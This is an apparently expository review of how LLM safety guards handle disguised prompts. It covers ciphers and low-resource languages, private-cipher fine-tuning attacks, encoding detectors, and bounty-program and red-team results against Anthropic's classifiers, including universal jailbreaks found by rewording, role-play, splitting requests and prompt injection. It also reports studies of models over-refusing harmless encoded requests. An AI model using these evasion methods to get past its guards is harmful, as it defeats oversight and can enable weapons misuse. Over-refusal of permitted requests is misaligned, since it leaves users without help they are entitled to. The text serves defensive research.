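A guard's failure to read a disguised prompt is dangerous when the guarded model can read it, which can happen only if the two are separate models. If both understand French, a question translated into French tests only the guard's judgement. If neither can decode a cipher, the guard may let the prompt through, but the guarded model can't answer it either.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) studies an extreme case where someone uses a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a private cipher. The fine-tuned model can then read messages that an outside monitor can't. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged at most 0.2% of harmful prompts written in each of seven such ciphers. The researchers dropped two other ciphers because the model could not write harmful answers in them even after fine-tuning.

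The next guarded model may be able to read a cipher that is too hard for today's. In the same experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reasoned poorly in cipher, and the gap between plain and enciphered reasoning was smaller in larger models. Because guards screen all the traffic, operators have a reason to keep them small, so the guarded model may often be able to read a cipher before its guard can.

One remedy is to train the classifier on the guarded model's own activations, as Anthropic did with its probe. This gives the classifier access to whatever information the guarded model has extracted from the input, although the classifier still has to learn to use it.

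### Languages missing from guard training

A language missing from a guard's safety training may still be common in the text its base model was pretrained on. This may be true of Italian, so testing a guard on Italian mainly shows whether its ability to detect harmful content carries over to another language. Konkani, an Indian language with far less writing online, may be scarce in both the safety training and the pretraining text, so testing on it also shows whether the guard can process the language.

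Guards seem to judge prompts well in languages they weren't trained on. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, translated an English safety dataset and trained guards on 2, 4, 6, 9 or 12 languages, then tested each guard on the same 17 languages. Average F1 on harmful prompts was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. The eight languages added between four and twelve were all among the test languages, yet the average rose by only one point. If those eight accounted for the whole rise, training on a language improved its own score by only about two points.

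Guards still seem to need some training beyond English. An earlier English-only guard with the same base model scored 63.9 on nine of these languages, while a guard trained on simple translations scored 84.8.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores by language on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts that people translated and labelled by hand:

| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian |
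|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 91.5 | 88.7 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 |

In strict mode, as *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains, the guard counts controversial prompts as unsafe.

*PL-Guard* (2025) lists the eight languages that Llama Guard officially supports. *OpenGuardrails* reports separate scores for ten languages, including four of those eight. Llama Guard 3 averages 48.5 on the four supported languages and 48.2 on the other six, so lack of official support made almost no difference to its scores. Its scores are low in all ten languages, perhaps because much toxic language falls outside its list of hazards.

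WildGuard's scores vary far more across languages. It does well in Spanish and Chinese but badly in Arabic. Joshi and colleagues describe it as lacking dedicated multilingual support, so its guard training can hardly explain these differences. A more likely cause is how much text in each language its base model was pretrained on.

### How a judgement of harm crosses languages

As with other disguises, a rule learned from plain English can judge "Comment faire du pain ?" correctly if the base model represents it almost as it does the English question. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured how nearly a model meets this condition. If eᵢ is an English sentence, lᵢ its translation and φ the representation at some layer of the model, their score is

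U = average over i of cos(φ(eᵢ), φ(lᵢ)) − average over i ≠ j of cos(φ(eᵢ), φ(lⱼ)).

The first term is high when sentences lie close to their own translations. The second subtracts the similarity that unrelated sentences would have anyway.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from that layer. It averaged 73.4% accuracy on four toxicity tests, while classifiers trained on three other layers averaged 59% to 68%. The higher accuracy at layer 57 fits the idea of a shared representation, but that layer may simply contain more information about meaning, whatever the language.

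Two other findings support the idea. The classifier generally did better in languages in which Llama could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, so detecting harm seems to depend on understanding the language. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes research that found "safety neurons" shared across languages. Targeting a few of them made models safer in less-resourced languages without making them less useful. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the shared neurons and observed the effect.

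### Languages scarce in pretraining

Verma and colleagues also compared their classifier with existing guards on seven English benchmarks translated into 52 languages and 20 ciphers. This table gives the average accuracy of five of the systems:

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
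| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| AegisGuard, "defensive" version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| A guard that flagged nothing | about 14% | about 14% | about 14% |
| A guard that flagged everything | about 86% | about 86% | about 86% |

The last two rows are calculations. One classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored about 0% on five benchmarks and 50% on the other two. Those five must therefore contain only harmful prompts, and about half the prompts in the other two must be harmless.

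All the guards did worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and WildGuard's accuracy fell by almost half. PolyGuard had the most multilingual training of these guards, with 1.91 million examples in 17 languages (*PolyGuard*, 2025), but its accuracy still fell by 15 points.

OMNIGUARD's score fell the least, but its 85.6% is no better than flagging everything would score. It can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent, since it scored 75% to 77% on the two mixed benchmarks, where flagging everything would score about 50%. Those figures cover all 73 languages and ciphers together, so they don't show how well it does in low-resource languages alone.

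In the cipher column, PolyGuard and AegisGuard fail in opposite ways. PolyGuard scored close to a guard that flags nothing, so it evidently let most enciphered prompts through. AegisGuard scored close to one that flags everything. It did better on ciphers than on low-resource languages, which would be surprising if it were decoding the ciphers, so it probably flags most text it can't interpret.

Verma and colleagues trained OMNIGUARD on 37 of the 73 languages and ciphers and withheld the other 36. On the withheld ones, OMNIGUARD averaged 81.9%, and a version of PolyGuard that they fine-tuned on the same 37 averaged 75.1%. OMNIGUARD's lead came entirely from the benchmarks that contain only harmful inputs. PolyGuard was about a point ahead on the two that also include harmless inputs, so OMNIGUARD's lead may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag any input.

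Many withheld languages also have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian was in training, so Croatian and Serbian, which were in the test, are more like new variants than new styles. Basque and Armenian, also in the test, have no close relatives.

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on English and ten Indian languages and tested it on six others. In those six, F1 for prompts ranged from 0.753 for Konkani to 0.839 for Nepali. Both usually use the same script as Hindi and Marathi, which were in the training data. *CREST* (2025), which uses a method designed to transfer between clusters of languages, reports that scores in unseen low-resource languages stayed close to those in trained ones.

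These tests may be easier than real use. Verma et al., Joshi et al. and Bramhecha et al. all used Google's translation service to make training data, and much of their test data is also translated from English prompts. Real speakers use slang, and many mix languages in one sentence. *BanglaVeilGuard* points out that research on the guards PolyGuard and CultureGuard does not directly study mixtures of Bangla and English or regional forms of Bangla.

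### Why one cipher need not teach another

French has a fixed vocabulary, and a base model may have seen millions of French sentences. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a key, and there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. Knowing one key doesn't help to read text written with another. With a Caesar shift of five, "bake bread" becomes "gfpj gwjfi". A guard that had learned only to undo a shift of three would turn this into "dcmg dtgcf", which is still nonsense.

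A guard might also learn a skill that carries over to new ciphers, either a general method of decoding, such as trying every shift, or the ability to recognize enciphered text. The second is probably much easier. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe that detects encoding itself, whether or not the content is harmful, and reports an AUC of at least 0.99 on encodings withheld from training. Near-perfect transfer between ciphers therefore doesn't require understanding the message. The guard that Peng and colleagues trained on Caesar shifts may have caught Morse code by recognizing that the text was encoded.

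The work on fine-tuning services has the same ambiguity, because its probe read the activations of the fine-tuned model and so had access to anything that model could decode. After training on four ciphers, the probe correctly classified 96.8% of harmful prompts in a new letter substitution, 99.3% in a new cipher that hides words in lines of poetry, and 99.5% in a cipher from an unfamiliar family. Training on plain text alone worked much less well, and adding a single family of ciphers brought most of the improvement.

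The paper suggests that the probe learned representations of harm that do not depend on the cipher. But all the enciphered prompts in its training data were harmful, and the harmless prompts were in plain text. The harmful prompts also went to models fine-tuned on a cipher, while the harmless ones went to models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. The probe could therefore have been detecting the harm, the cipher or the fine-tuning. Testing it on harmless enciphered prompts would have taken little extra work, because the researchers had already used such prompts to teach the models each cipher.

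Verma and colleagues' results on ciphers are also hard to interpret, because eight of their twelve withheld ciphers are Caesar shifts and the training data contained six other Caesar shifts. Even so, OMNIGUARD was less accurate on ciphers than a classifier that flags everything would be.

In another experiment, they put both harmful and harmless text into computer code, as a list, a stack or a string. A classifier trained only on plain English was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new format, it was right nearly every time. It can't have done this by flagging all code, because the harmless text was in code too. However, the harmful requests and the harmless comments came from different datasets, so it may have learned to tell the datasets apart.

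### Blocking, decoding and judging the answer

A guard that can't read a text can block it, have another system decode it, or wait and judge the answer.

To block an encoded prompt, a guard only has to notice the encoding. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a simple filter that flags text with unusually few characters per token, the unit into which a language model splits text. A common word such as "bread" may be a single token of five characters, while "euhdg" might be split into "eu", "hd" and "g", averaging 1.7 characters each. The filter needs no training or knowledge of the cipher. It could also flag harmless text in some languages, since tokenizers tend to break up words in languages that were scarce in the data used to build them.

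A filter of this kind would miss words hidden in ordinary poetry, and even a large language model has difficulty with them. In the tests on private ciphers, a Claude model told to look for coded messages caught every harmful prompt in five ciphers based on letters or numbers, but only 81% in one poetry cipher and 46% in the other.

Another reason Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic give for blocking coded communication is that they want the input classifier to stop prompts that would produce answers their output classifier couldn't judge.

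Decoding a message before classifying it avoids blocking harmless messages just because they are encoded. Sharma and colleagues decode answers when they grade attacks, though not in the guard itself. A model reads the prompt, judges whether the answer might be in something other than plain English and, if so, writes instructions for decoding it, which a separate step then applies. A guard could do the same, but this would need extra model calls and add a delay.

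A guard can decode an enciphered prompt if it can find or guess the key. A program can try all 25 Caesar shifts almost instantly, and a user who teaches the model a cipher in the conversation has to include the key. But if an attacker fine-tunes the model on a private cipher, only that model has the key. When the researchers asked such a model to judge its own inputs, it caught between 87% and nearly 100% of the harmful prompts, depending on the cipher. However, the attacker chooses the training data and could also train the model to give false verdicts. Translating prompts into English before screening has a similar weakness, because translation is usually worst in the languages the guard reads least well.

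If the guard judges the model's answer instead of the prompt, the prompt's disguise doesn't matter as long as the answer is in plain English. False positives should then be about as rare as they are for plain text. However, the operator has to pay to generate answers that the guard may block, and an attacker can ask for the answer in cipher too. A guard that sees the whole exchange can sometimes handle disguised answers, which are also often of lower quality.

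### Harmless code, data and puzzles

People have ordinary reasons to send encoded text. A programmer may paste an image in Base64, an analyst may paste a column of hexadecimal numbers, and someone may want help with a cryptogram. If 3% of the prompts to a coding assistant contained such text, a guard that blocked all encoded text would refuse at least that share, about eight times the increase in refusals that Anthropic measured on its general chat traffic. Anthropic's rule is narrower, so an encoded image in an otherwise clear conversation may get through.

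Few papers measure how often classifiers flag harmless encoded text. The highest measured rate is about 91%, for Akhi's retrained prompt-injection detector. The encoding probe in *MIRAGE* raised no false alarms on 1,489 harmless responses, but these were ordinary text. *MIRAGE* warns that this result does not tightly limit the false-positive rate on text that resembles an encoding.

Besides Llama and Qwen, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested the chat models Tülu 3 and a version of Mistral. Tülu 3 refused 48% of harmless requests written in homoglyphs, compared with 16% in plain text, and the Mistral model refused 63%, compared with 1%. The Mistral model could not decode any requests in mathematical bold letters and refused all of them, harmful or harmless. Zhang and colleagues also cite a test by Handa and colleagues that put harmless requests with alarming vocabulary into five ciphers,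 and up to 40% were flagged as unsafe.

Some of these refusals were not deliberate, because the grader also counted responses that only repeated the encoded text or were irrelevant. Two annotators checked a sample and put about half to two thirds of the "refusals" in that category. Such responses do not help the user, but they do not necessarily mean that the model judged the message dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through three stages of training. The training data included harmless prompts chosen to reduce needless refusals. Between the first stage and the last, the model's refusal rate fell from 45% to 16% on harmless plain requests and from 79% to 48% on harmless requests written in homoglyphs. It still refused 94% of harmful requests in homoglyphs, down from 99%. If guards respond in the same way, developers could reduce false positives on a disguise before anyone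 has used it.

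## When people search for new styles

Most of the tests so far used disguises that researchers had fixed in advance. Attackers can instead drop the disguises a guard blocks and keep using the ones that get through.

In an extreme example, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that flags text a language model rates as improbable. It blocked all 100 prompts that carried an optimized string of characters and none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. The filter would block half of an even mixture, but an attacker who tried one of each would switch to fluent prompts, and the filter would then block nothing.

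### Sampling styles and searching for one

Suppose 5% of all possible new styles get past a guard. On a random sample of new styles the guard would catch about 95%, however large the sample. An attacker needs only one style that works. If each style gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n styles does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, an attacker who tries 20 styles succeeds with probability 64%, and one who tries 90 succeeds with probability 99%.

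Styles are not independent, though. A guard that cannot decode one cipher probably cannot decode a similar one, and a guard that judges one kind of role-play well probably copes with others. The chance of finding an opening depends heavily on how closely the outcomes are tied together:

| Outcomes of the 20 styles | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| Four groups of five, with the same outcome within each group | 19% |
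| All the same | 5% |

Correlation makes the first success less likely, but after that it helps the attacker, because similar styles will probably work too. The formula also leaves out what people learn from failure. A prompt that fails immediately and an answer that stops halfway reveal different things about the guard, and an attacker can use either to choose the next attempt. The true chance could therefore be higher than 64%.

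### One answer and a universal jailbreak

A single successful jailbreak may not help an attacker much. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They argue that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps of a complex process and could not tell which answers were wrong.

They illustrate this with a process of N steps. Based on their most successful human attacker, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6ᴺ, which is 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten.

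The assumption of independence is doubtful here too, but in this case it makes the attacker look too weak. A strategy that works on one chemistry question is more likely than average to work on the next, and an attacker can use a different strategy for each step.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale scores the number of tasks a technique works on separately from how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A technique that works on few tasks can still get a high rating if a single answer is dangerous enough.

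### The first bounty program

Before publishing *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype, and 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

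Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in their summary is close to the low end of the range. Of the 113 reports participants submitted, nine answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

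The participants tried role-play, encodings, gradual escalation over many turns and well-known jailbreak templates. The best reports relied mostly on rewording requests to sound harmless and on getting very long answers. Sharma and colleagues note that none of the successful reports used established universal techniques, which leave the harmful request intact.

This suggests that a disguise alone rarely got past the prototype. It doesn't show that the prototype had learned a concept of harm, because the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a guard that blocks that much will stop many unfamiliar disguises whatever it has learned.

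One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. People who search for weaknesses search the whole system, so they found an error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports in an update to its blog post that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

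Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second participant's jailbreak borderline, because that person had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last level. The other two got answers to every question but had no single strategy that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

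The demonstration's results are compatible with the bounty program's, though they may seem to show a weaker guard. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, participants in a 4,720-hour program would find none about 28% of the time. Counting the borderline case as a second find lowers that to 8%. The questions and the grading also differed, and Anthropic gives no separate refusal rate for the guards in the demonstration.

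The most successful strategies included ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing key words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. All are familiar styles, and the training data for Constitutional Classifiers already covered several of them. Anthropic's categories are too broad to show how new each attack was, but they suggest that people can break a guard by trying variants and combinations of known styles, without inventing a new one.

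Anthropic points out that the demonstration favored attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a live service it could have retrained them after an attack. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

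### Judging whole exchanges

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues report human red teaming of a system with separate input and output classifiers on that model, and of three successors. They count high-risk finds, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

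| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per thousand attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

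Four of the 13 attacks on the first system got it to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Anthropic's summary of this work mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, which matches the public demonstration but omits these four.

The exchange classifier was meant to catch the split requests and disguised answers that had got past the first system. The rate of high-risk finds fell by about half with this classifier and by almost three quarters with the final system. The newer systems also refused ordinary traffic less often, so they did not do better simply by blocking more of everything.

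High-risk finds are so rare that luck could explain some of these differences. If the first and last systems were equally strong and attempts were independent, the last would have had at most one of their 14 combined finds about 15% of the time. The evidence of a difference is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had eight of the 21 finds, in 993,000 attempts, and luck alone would give them a share that small only about 4.5% of the time. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between programs, and the systems guarded different models.

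Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a guard can catch a style it initially misses once the model begins to answer. When an attacker breaks up a request, the prompt may look harmless, but the model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers the input classifiers were trained to block.

Training did carry over to a new style here, although Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often this happens. As with the other results on ciphers, the classifier doesn't need to understand the request. An attacker might evade it by finding a way to reassemble the request that looks nothing like a cipher.

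The attacker also has to get a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. One attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, but the other removed only about half. An attacker searching for a disguise that gets past the guard can look for one that also keeps the answers good.

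### Replaying earlier attacks

Human attacks are expensive to collect, so developers reuse them to test later guards. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty program, the prototype's two classifiers together cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. Classifiers trained with Sharma and colleagues' improved method did even better and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the participants had written those prompts to defeat the prototype, as the team cautions, and nobody had searched for weaknesses in the improved classifiers.

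Cunningham and colleagues ran a stricter kind of replay on about 7,000 exchanges, and their best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. The test was stricter because they had never trained a classifier on anything those red teamers wrote, so a guard could not do well merely because it had learned one attacker's habits or been trained on an earlier draft of the same attack.

Even so, the writers could not respond to what the new probe blocked. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, which Cunningham and colleagues say may understate the attacks' success rate. They found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

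The same exchanges gave them a reason to combine the probe with a classifier. The scores of the two agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers trained on the same kind of data, and averaging them stopped more attacks than either did alone. A second detector is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If two detectors miss attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss the same attack with probability

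p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks would both miss 0.25% of them if their misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 2.6%, about ten times as many.

### One guard and two attack families

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured such correlations for seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small chat model. The strongest safeguard was a guard with 8 billion parameters that checked both prompts and answers. They tried three times to get answers to each of 100 harmful requests, using two families of automated attack. One family recombined stock sentences, and the other used a language model to rewrite its own prompts.

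| | Recombined sentences | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompts per request (median) | 720 | 24 |
| Attack success with no safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Attack success with the guard | 3% | 19% |

The guard looks excellent in the first column and poor in the second. The second family did better against the guard with only a thirtieth of the search budget, so a larger budget can't explain its success. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard recognized the stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewritten requests resembled harmless ones. Rewording was also one of the two most successful strategies in Anthropic's first bounty program.

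The guard looks even worse when compared with the result for no safeguard in the last column, where the second family succeeded on 22% of attempts. The guard seems to have stopped few attacks that would otherwise have worked. This comparison may slightly understate the guard's effect, because Alotaibi and Ahmed generally started their searches against a safeguard from the best prompts found against the bare model, which gave those searches extra time.

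The two families together got past the guard in 64 of 300 attempts. Testing with the first family alone would have revealed only nine of those. A developer who tested only with that family, however thoroughly, would have missed most of the guard's weaknesses.

The guard may have trained on either kind of attack, so this was not a held-out test. Each attack used a single search method and no human attackers, so a determined person might exceed even the worse figure.

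The other safeguards added little. Searches against different safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests, but so did two separate searches against the model with no safeguard, whose results had a correlation of 0.62. Differences in how easily the model answered each request explained most of the overlap. This is another reason not to treat attempts in different styles as independent, since a request the model answers easily is likely to succeed in several styles.

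Combining the safeguards also gave the attacker a new target to search against. Based on separate tests of the six weaker safeguards, attacks should have gotten past all six on 47% of attempts, but the first attack family succeeded on 57% when it searched against all six at once. With the guard included, the full stack let through 2%, statistically no better than the guard's 3%. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for the guard alone.

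### Experts with more time

The bounty programs missed some jailbreaks that experts found. For the system with a small and a larger exchange classifier, no participant found a universal jailbreak with answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert red teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

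Nobody has yet reported a universal jailbreak of the final system in a paper, but its red teaming lasted about 1,736 hours. If red teamers found universal jailbreaks at the public demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in that time about 63% of the time.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also shows that finding them is getting harder in some areas. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold. Expert time is more informative here than a detection rate because it measures the effort an attacker needs. That time can fall quickly when someone automates the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

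Developers can make working disguises harder to find by blocking more requests than they need to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the cyberattack requests that its classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a disguise that makes a request look only slightly safer may still fail. A successful jailbreak may also unlock only the harmless requests in the margin.

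Anthropic places a bypass found by Amazon researchers in this minor category. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and it thought full robustness was probably impossible for any model.
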